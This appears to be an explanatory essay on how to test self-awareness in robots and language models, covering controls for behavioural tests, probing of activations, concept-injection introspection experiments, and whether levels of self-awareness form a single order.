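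A few failures are also weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability. A robot that fails all of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as high as nearly 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting such an upper bound on the size of an effect, rather than only that no significant difference appeared.

### Six tests and their shortcuts

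| Test | Lowest level sufficient to pass | Known shortcut | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency preference | Level 1: detecting what moves with one's own body | Preferring one picture for its looks or rhythm | Compare a live picture with a recording of the same body |
| Mark test | Level 3, for the body only: using the reflection to learn about one's own body | Feeling the mark, or checking oneself after seeing a mark on "somebody else" | Use a mark that cannot be felt, and show a marked look-alike behind glass |
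| Delayed replay | Level 3: recognizing one's body in a picture that does not move with it | Seeing a sticker on a familiar head and checking one's own, with no thought of the past | Show recordings of identical bodies that only a memory of one's own movements can tell apart |
| Audience effects | None: reacting to a face | Treating a face as an obstacle or a signal | Keep the watcher in view and change only what the watcher can see |
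| Direct questions | None: storing the answer | Reciting a sentence from training or instructions | Ask for consequences that nobody taught, and change the fact to see whether the answer changes |
| Probe for own position | None: carrying information about position | The probe learns the task by itself, or reads something that goes along with position | Train a second probe on shuffled positions, then edit the activations and watch the steering |

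"None" means that a system without any self-knowledge could pass the uncontrolled test. A pass with the control in place can support a stronger conclusion. For audience effects, it suggests that the agent represents what the watcher can see, but not that it represents how it looks to the watcher.

Direct questions are the hardest to control. In one item from AwarenessBench, the test set by Li and colleagues, a model must say whether it could more feasibly persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on charm, wit and beauty. A model could reach the right answer by reasoning about what a chatbot can do, but it could also choose that answer because the word "messages" is associated with "AI". Removing part of the evidence can expose this kind of guessing. When Ziliotto and colleagues took away the mirror, several models kept stating their own colour.

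### How much a pass should change one's mind

Suppose a fifth of the robots that might take a mirror test can recognize their own bodies. Those with the ability pass 90 per cent of the time, and those without it pass half the time through a shortcut. Out of 100 robots, 18 of the 20 with the ability will pass, and so will 40 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 58 that pass have the ability, or 31 per cent. A pass raises the probability from 0.2 to just 0.31. In general,

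P(ability | pass) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*]

where *p* is the probability before the test, *a* is the pass rate with the ability and *s* is the pass rate without it.

Suppose the researchers add a control that makes the test harder for all the robots. The pass rate falls to 80 per cent for robots with the ability and 5 per cent for those without it. Then 16 of the 20 robots with the ability pass, and 4 of the 80 without it pass by the shortcut, so the probability that a robot that passes has the ability rises to 0.80. The control is worth having even though it makes some capable robots fail.

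Repeating the first test would not help as much. If half the robots that lack the ability have a shortcut that works every time, ten passes in a row are hardly better evidence than one.

A failure lowers the probability that a robot has the ability to about 0.05 in both versions. But suppose only 30 per cent of robots with the ability pass, perhaps because most of them have no reason to touch a mark. Elephants and magpies pass at about that rate. If 5 per cent of robots without the ability still pass by using the shortcut, 90 out of 100 robots fail, and 14 of those 90 have the ability. A failure then lowers the probability only from 0.2 to 0.16.

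These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for animals. With machines, researchers can estimate the shortcut rate by building a system that has only the shortcut and testing it. Guo and colleagues did the simplest version of this when they measured how often a program reached the mark by moving its hand at random.

### Reading a network's activations

Behavioural tests treat the agent as a closed box. With an artificial agent, researchers can also look inside. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a chosen quantity from these numbers. For a robot's position, it could be

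(*x̂*, *ŷ*) = *W***h** + **b**

where **h** is the list of activations, *x̂* and *ŷ* are the estimated coordinates, and *W* and **b** are numbers that the researchers fit. They would record unit 14's activations at thousands of moments along with its true position, choose the *W* and **b** that give the smallest errors, and check the result on moments they had held back. To choose between categories, the probe computes a score for each one in the same way and converts the scores into probabilities.

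A probe may score well partly because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier work had done. To account for the probe's contribution, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task. For a probe that reads a word's part of speech, for example, they assign each word a random part of speech and train a second probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two probes' accuracies, a definition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses.

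The random-label control works only if the activations contain nothing that would help a probe learn the random labels. If they identify each word, the probe can learn which label goes with which word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe learned 74.48 per cent of the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective.

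For quantities such as position, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead of accuracies. It trains a control probe on shuffled values and scores the real probe as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the control's. If a probe for unit 14's position was wrong by half a metre on average and the control by 5 metres, the score would be 0.9.

Researchers now also choose controls to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurred. One control gave all states from the same point in the reasoning a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states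 from the same point, and every probe in the main results beat it. A position probe needs a similar control, because if unit 14 drives the same route every morning, the probe might be detecting the time of day instead of the position. Shuffling the positions among mornings, but only within the same minute, would let the control probe use the time of day equally well.

### Information that a network has but does not use

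Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the language model OLMo 3 read nine short sentences while the researchers disturbed its activations during one of them. The model then had to say which sentence it was. Early in OLMo 3's training, a probe on its activations identified the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as guessing.

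The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because each probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The gap had also shrunk by the end of this stage of development, before any training as a chatbot, when the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6. But Rubin and colleagues found part of the signal even in an untrained network with random weights, where a probe scored 37.2 per cent and a control with shuffled labels 11.3. Such a network has learned nothing about itself, but its structure still carries traces of a disturbance forward. Likewise, a robot's camera image could leave traces of the robot's position in a network that never uses them.

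To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did this with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which discs were where. The researchers then added numbers to the activations so that the probe's output showed a disc as belonging to the other player. If the network used this information, its predicted moves should become legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions per position, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10.

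The same experiment on unit 14 would shift the robot's internal position estimate 2 metres to the left. If the robot then steered right to compensate, the estimate would be part of a self-model. If it drove on as before, the probe would have found information about the robot that the robot does not use, at least for steering.

### A probe finds what its labels describe

Othello-GPT also shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the experimenter's labels. When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, accuracy was about 75 per cent. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, accuracy rose above 99 per cent.

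The network predicts the moves of both players, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. The label "belonging to whoever moves next" would describe the same squares, and a probe trained with it would be identical. The researchers found a distinction that the network uses and chose "mine" and "yours" as convenient names for it, so the result does not show that the network represents a self.

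The same applies to a position probe. If researchers train a probe on unit 14's activations, labelled with its coordinates, the probe will output coordinates. They might call this output "the robot's position", "the camera's position" or "my position", and all three names fit equally well as long as the camera stays on the robot. Editing the activations would show that the robot steers by this position, but not that the network marks the position as its own.

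One way to separate these possibilities is to switch which body the agent controls. Suppose a controller sees two robots, units 9 and 14, through an overhead camera and can drive either one. Researchers train a probe to read the position of whichever robot obeys the commands, using runs with each. They then start a new run with the commands driving unit 14 and secretly redirect them to unit 9 halfway through. At first the probe's reading should stay with unit 14, since the picture hasn't changed. A representation of unit 14 in particular would stay there, so if the reading moves to unit 9 after a few commands, the network is probably tracking which body it controls. In that case, editing the position estimate should change how the controller steers unit 9.

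Even a pass would show only that "mine" means "obeys my commands", which is Level 1 again. Even that is more than standard reinforcement learning agents could reliably manage in the games De Freitas and colleagues designed. A language model can sometimes do it by reasoning. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a game in which DeepSeek V3.2 received a list of coloured objects and possible actions, without an explanation of the game. It spent much of its first turn, over 12,000 characters of reasoning, considering which object it might be. Then it chose "up", saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that it controlled that object. That was a single run, but it shows how a model can work out which body is its own without having learned the body's dynamics.

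### Could a robot without language show artifact knowledge?

An agent that can't speak would have to show by its actions that it applies facts about training to itself. Planning around a habit it has never seen itself show would be better evidence than behaving as its training shaped it, which doesn't count because every trained agent does that.

Suppose unit 14 has no memory of its training, but can watch other robots train through a window. In the red hall, a bell rings when a robot turns left at a yellow line, and in the green hall, a bell rings when a robot stops at one. Later, in the warehouse, robots from the red hall turn left at yellow lines and those from the green hall stop, although no bell rings. Each robot has a panel on its back in the colour of the hall where it trained. Unit 14's panel is green, but it can see the panel only in a mirror.

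Unit 14 now has to choose between two routes, each crossed by a yellow line. On one, a robot that stops at the line will get caught in an automatic door. On the other, a robot that turns left at the line will hit a shelf. If unit 14 expects its training to make it stop, it should avoid the route with the door. To check that it is using the panel and not some internal trace of the habit, the researchers could swap the panel for a red one. Its habit would not change, but if it is using the panel, it should now avoid the route with the shelf.

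Unit 14 could use a shortcut based on colour. It could learn that robots with green panels stop, see that it has a green panel, and expect to stop. Applying a fact about a kind of robot to itself would be an achievement, but it would not require any idea of training.

A control could remove this shortcut by showing unit 14 the green hall but never a robot that had left it. In the hall, robots would turn left as often as they stopped, and the bell would ring only when they stopped. Unit 14 could then not rely on the colour rule or on counting what the robots did. It would have to infer that robots make a habit of any action the bell follows, and that this had happened to it. The researchers would also have to count only its first attempt, because it could learn the right route through reward on later ones.

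Passing this version would be fairly good evidence that unit 14 knew it had been trained, though it might represent the bell only as a cause of habits and not as part of anybody's plan. Passing would not show that unit 14 knew it was made, because a clever guide dog, which is trained but not made, could in principle pass too. Failing would show very little, because the test requires good eyesight, the use of a mirror, learning by observation and planning ahead, and a robot might lack any of these.

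### Do models' reports depend on their internal states?

Researchers can ask a language model about its internal state, then change that state to see whether the answer changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier words, and it must represent the state as a state of its own before reporting it. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly.

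By these conditions, a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is not introspecting, because it learned the phrase in training. It may still know the fact without introspection, as Neisser knew that he had a liver.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, sometimes added such a pattern, and asked whether the model detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

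In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's previous answer, where it made no sense. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its judgement of whether it had meant to say the word therefore depended partly on those earlier activations, not only on where the word appeared in the conversation.

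Later work suggests that a model needs less self-knowledge to detect an injection than it would seem to need to name one correctly. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected 53.9 per cent of injections at its best layer but named no more than 13.9 per cent correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The models seem to detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. At one setting, Qwen also said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

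*Latent Introspection* (2026) found more sensitivity to content. Its researchers stopped injecting the concept before asking the question, so that the injection could not directly push the model towards a word. Under some prompts, the model's answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers attribute this to later processing of what remains of the injected pattern, and do not claim that the model represents its own states as such.

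Two studies looked for the machinery behind such reports:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found components that respond to a disturbance and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". When the researchers weakened a model's learned tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Some failures to report an injection may therefore come from a trained reluctance to claim inner states.
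- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three models which of ten words they had disturbed. On average the models were right 44 to 66 per cent of the time, where guessing a position would give 10. One small group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and another affected where. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different word, the models most often named that word instead.

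These interventions show that the reports depend on internal states, but a very simple mechanism's reports could depend on them too. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect injections reliably without representing itself.

To see what models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well at detecting injections, often classified these prompts as injections too. When it could also choose "textual manipulation", it performed close to chance. It seemed to detect that something was odd without distinguishing a change in its activations from a change in the prompt. Claude models may do somewhat better,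 since in one of Lindsey's experiments they could repeat a sentence accurately and separately report a concept injected while they read it. But nobody outside Anthropic can run the new control on those models' activations.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not a direct translation of it. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Under the lowest-sufficient-level rule, the experiments are evidence that a model can detect unusual activity in its own network, but not yet that it represents that activity as its own.

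Reports about more ordinary states are even less reliable. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states respond to changes in their activations, but are not specific to the state being rated. Asking the question also disturbs the state. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether models have better access to their own states than an outside observer does.

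The closest of these experiments to artifact knowledge concerns dispositions that researchers deliberately trained into a model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had preferences, for instance about noise and price, which the model was shown only through example choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight each feature had.

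After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that did not, and measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate models' reports probably drew on some of the same stored preferences as their choices.

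A model can therefore learn to describe a disposition it acquired in training without seeing examples of the description. It could do so without representing training as the cause. To test whether it represents the cause, researchers could ask it to predict how its choices would differ if it had been trained on different example choices, then train a copy on those different examples to check the prediction.

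## Whether the levels form a single order

Atkinson and colleagues trained a model that learned to describe preferences it had acquired in training. No newborn could do this, but a newborn can tell its own touch from someone else's, and the model has no sense of touch. Since each has an ability the other lacks, neither simply has more self-awareness, as one of them would if the levels formed a single order.

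Numbering the levels suggests that a system at any given level also has the abilities of all the lower levels. We can call this the ladder claim. If there are five levels and a system either has or lacks each one, 32 combinations are possible. The ladder claim allows only six of them: no levels, Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. A single system with any of the other 26 would refute the claim.

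Rochat writes that self-awareness develops "layers after layers, in a cumulative consolidation", which is close to the ladder claim. Since Rochat also thinks that adults move between levels all day, the claim must be about what people are able to do, not what they are doing at a given moment. For example, a tennis player absorbed in a match is still able to recognize herself in a mirror.

*Are There Degrees of Self-Consciousness?* (Millière, 2019) examines a stronger version, the "scaffolding model". It holds that nobody can be self-conscious in a sophisticated way without being self-conscious in every more basic way at the same time. The model doesn't follow from the order in which children develop these abilities. Children may feel their bodies before they can think about themselves, but adults might still be able to think about themselves without feeling their bodies.

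### When one kind of self-awareness disappears

Millière distinguishes awareness of one's body, awareness of where one is, and thinking about oneself, and looks for cases in which one occurs without another. In some out-of-body experiences, people feel that they have no body but still see a scene from a particular point. The drug DMT can have a similar effect. In one study, almost all participants lost awareness of their bodies for several minutes, and users of the drug can say where they were in relation to what they hallucinated.

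The reverse also seems to happen. A deafblind woman told Millière that when she relaxes in the bath without her cochlear implants, she loses all sense of where she is but remains "aware of my body and limbs". A patient screamed, "Oh God! I am leaving my body" while the surgeon Wilder Penfield was stimulating their brain. The patient could evidently still think about themselves while losing the sense of having a body.

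These are mostly reports made afterwards, and people may have had sensations that they later forgot. Even if the reports are accurate, they are evidence only against the scaffolding model. The woman in the bath has not lost the ability to locate herself, since she can do it again when she gets out.

Brain damage can permanently remove an ability. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, studied a man known as R, whose amnesia is so severe that they could rely on him to forget within 15 minutes that they had put eye shadow on his nose. In their layered scheme, recognizing oneself and one's own actions is the foundation, and autobiographical memory and introspection are additions. R's amnesia had partly damaged his autobiographical self, but he could still recognize himself, identify his own actions and reflect on his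 own thinking. Introspection, like the abilities K.C. kept, can therefore survive damage to autobiographical memory. R had not lost the foundation, so his case is not evidence against the claim that everything else depends on it.

Comparing species shows that two abilities can appear together in children without depending on each other. One test of whether toddlers recognize their own body as an obstacle has them push a cart attached to a blanket they are standing on. According to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, children develop this ability in the second half of their second year, about when they start to pass the mark test. But *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* reports that dogs can pass a body-as-obstacle test although they fail the mark test, and concludes that self-representation is an array of more or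 less connected skills.

They also suggest that dogs fail the mark test because it relies on sight, when smell may matter more to them. A level may seem to be missing only because the test is unsuitable. If one of the Kenyan children who left the mark alone cared what her neighbours thought of her, that would not show that she had Level 5 without Level 3.

### From a scale to a profile

Researchers have had a similar argument about consciousness. Clinicians traditionally rank patients' states on a scale from coma to full wakefulness. In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen objected that these states differ in several ways, so no single scale can order them all.

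*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, by Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), applies this objection to animals. An elephant probably has a richer experience of smells than a human but a less detailed experience of sights, so asking which of them perceives more richly overall has no good answer. Birch and colleagues describe each species by a profile on five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of good and bad feelings, unity of experience at one moment, connection of experience over time, and self-awareness. These dimensions are distinct but may be correlated. For example, an animal with a stronger sense of time might also tend to have a stronger sense of self.

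Profiles can still contain levels, since the last dimension has three in order. The lowest is the ability to tell changes caused by one's own movements from other changes. The second is awareness of one's body as a lasting object, and the third is awareness of oneself as a subject of experiences, distinct from other subjects.

One can also reject a single scale and still accept degrees. Millière points out that somebody either has money or doesn't, yet people who have it can have more or less. *Degrees of Consciousness*, by the philosopher Andrew Lee, argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees and that the main objections to this view fail. Even if Lee is right, knowing where one's arm is and knowing that one is a robot might not be degrees of the same thing.

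Meertens and colleagues propose profiles for artificial systems. They set four requirements for any evaluation of awareness:

- It must suit the setting in which the system works. A warehouse robot and a medical classifier need different tests.
- It must have several dimensions, so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another.
- It must work at different scales. Testing one drone may reveal little about what a swarm can do.
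- It must predict how well a system will perform particular tasks, while measuring general abilities that allow comparison with other systems.

To meet the last requirement, they separate dimensions, abilities and tasks. Spatial awareness is a dimension, navigation is an ability within it, and finding the way around a particular warehouse is a task. To show that it can navigate, a system has to succeed reliably with different layouts, lighting and obstacles, so evaluators need a set of tasks for each ability.

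Meertens and colleagues' five provisional dimensions are awareness of space, time, one's own physical state, one's own information processing, and the actions one can take. A profile gives a separate score for each. They sketch hypothetical profiles for a swarm of delivery robots, an agricultural gripper and a network that classifies medical images, but leave others to choose the tests, which may be the hardest part. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) applied Birch and colleagues' framework to crows and their relatives and reported difficulty assigning precise values.

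Meertens and colleagues use "self-awareness" only for the third dimension, a system's ability to monitor and respond to its physical state. A robot that detects a broken motor could get full marks without knowing what it is or how it came to be that way. They allow evaluators to choose other dimensions for other systems, so evaluators could add artifact knowledge, but it would need its own dimension.

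A higher profile is not always better. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment that varied how much information a swarm of robots had while moving boxes. The robots knew either which quarter of the area a box was in or its exact location, and they could either only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm was not most efficient when it had the most information of both kinds.

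### A robot that guesses what it is

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, graded a robot on Rochat's levels. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, to the sensors of a small wheeled robot. The model received camera pictures, the robot's position, speed and acceleration, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, and a summary of its earlier guesses. It had to use these to say what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. The researchers avoided technical terms that might give the answer away. For example, they called the sensors "sources of information".

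At first the model called itself a "static sensing unit". Later it described itself as a mobile indoor robot that used proximity sensors to avoid obstacles. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings.

Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as a drone hovering in place. Without the summary of earlier guesses, its scores jumped between 0 and 5, especially for movement. Removing any one of the other sensors made little difference.

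Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the system clearly reaches Rochat's Levels 1 and 2, partly reaches Level 3 and shows elements of Level 4. They did not test Level 5. The methods do not support this grading well.

Level 1 depends on contingency, the match between an agent's own movements and what it senses, but a separate navigation program drove the robot. Gemini received measurements of the robot's motion, not the commands that produced it, and it output descriptions rather than actions. Because it had no movements of its own to compare with what it sensed, the experiment could not test whether it could tell changes it caused from other changes.

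For Level 3, the researchers gave the model only partial credit because it never named the exact product, a Mecabot Pro, as a score of 5 required. Rochat's Level 3 instead requires recognizing an image as one's own body, which a robot that can name its product might not be able to do.

The ratings also measure plausibility more than accuracy. On average, the model estimated that the robot was 24 cm long, 34 cm high and 34 cm wide, when it was 54 cm long, 23 cm high and 58 cm wide. Each figure was wrong by between 41 and 56 per cent, but the size estimates still scored more than 3 out of 5. The judge was also Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have favoured answers like its own. There was only one robot, so a model that tended to guess "indoor robot" regardless of the readings would have scored well.

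The researchers examined the order of the levels using structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly quantities influence one another, given a diagram of possible influences. They found that the model's identification of itself strongly affected how it interpreted its movement, while the reverse effect was negligible. Their explanation is that infants have to learn what they are by moving around, but a language model already has a great deal of information about robots. Once it guesses that it is a robot, it can infer how it probably moves.

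If this is right, a language model can learn about itself in a different order from a child. The explanation is plausible, but the statistics are weak support for it. Each guess influenced the next, so the 657 observations were not independent. It is also unclear where they all came from, because three and a half minutes of exploration at the stated rate of one reading per second would give about 210. Removing the camera doesn't show whether the model's identity shaped its account of its movement or the reverse, because it removed evidence about both. A better test would be to tell the model falsely that it was a drone and see whether its account of its movement changed, then give it a false account of its movement and see whether its description of what it was changed.

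A further control would test whether the task involves the self at all. Researchers could give the same recordings to a copy of Gemini with no connection to the robot and ask what kind of thing produced them. If this copy did equally well, the original task would have measured only the ability to identify a machine from its sensor readings.

### Three invented profiles

Suppose evaluators score three systems from 0 to 3 on five kinds of self-knowledge. A score of 0 means that the system lacks the ability, 1 that it succeeds only with help, 2 that it succeeds reliably in familiar conditions, and 3 that it also succeeds in new ones. The first system is a robot that learns a model of its own body. The second is an agent that plays video games in which it controls a different character each time. The third is a language model. The scores are invented:

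| Kind of self-knowledge | Body-modelling robot | Game-playing agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which movements it causes | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The shape and position of its body | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Which past events happened to it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How it appears to others | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What kind of thing it is and how it was made | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each of the three agents scores lower than each of the others on at least one row. Their totals are equal when every row counts equally, but other weights would change the order. Counting the first row twice would put the game-playing agent first, counting the second row twice would put the robot first, and counting the last row twice would put the language model first. The evaluators cannot determine which weights to use from the scores alone.

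Rearranging the levels would not make them a ladder. If a score of 2 or more counts as having an ability, the robot can tell which movements it causes but doesn't know what kind of thing it is, while the language model knows what kind of thing it is but can't tell which movements it causes. Whichever ability is placed lower, one of the two systems has the higher one without it. The levels can form a ladder only if, for any two systems, one has every ability the other has.

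Chen and Tan's robot arm and a chatbot are a real pair of this kind. One could object that a chatbot doesn't lack bodily self-knowledge, because the question doesn't apply to it. But then the scale has no place for chatbots, so it still doesn't put all machines in one order.

### Full and partial rankings

A partial ranking, unlike a full one, leaves some pairs of systems unranked. The simplest kind puts one system above another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Birch and colleagues use this rule within vision, where they separate how much an animal sees at once, how fine a difference it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that does better on all three has richer visual experience overall. If each of two species leads on a different dimension, Birch and colleagues suggest it may be better to compare the three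 separately.

The rule gives no order for the three invented systems, but it can rank versions of one system. Suppose engineers give the robot a better memory, which raises its score for past events from 1 to 2 and leaves its other scores unchanged. The new version then ranks above the old one, whatever weight anyone gives to memory.

Adding dimensions makes a profile more informative but leaves fewer pairs of systems that can be ranked. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one system would outscore the other on every dimension in half of all pairs when there are two dimensions, but in only one pair in 16 when there are five. Real abilities are often related, so the true share would probably be higher, but evaluators who want to compare systems still have a reason not to split self-awareness into too many dimensions.

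### Where levels still work

The ladder claim may be true of a narrower group, such as children, if nearly all of them acquire Rochat's levels in the same order and keep each one they acquire. Children have similar bodies and brains, and other people bring them up, so a regular order is not surprising. The claim could also be true of a series of robots if each new model kept all the abilities of the last and added one. But the engineers would have chosen that order, and another company could build the same abilities in a different order.

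Some steps are prerequisites for others in any system. A robot cannot know that training produced its dispositions unless it can represent training and apply facts to itself. A child who recognizes herself in an old photograph must be able to recognize herself in a picture. Other dependencies, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' humanoid, hold only for a particular way of learning.

Prerequisites like these can branch. Unit 14 needs some way of linking information to itself both to recognize its reflection and to recognize that a training record is about it. It also needs to understand how a mirror image relates to its body to recognize the reflection, and it needs a concept of training to understand the record. Engineers could therefore give it either ability first, or only one of them.
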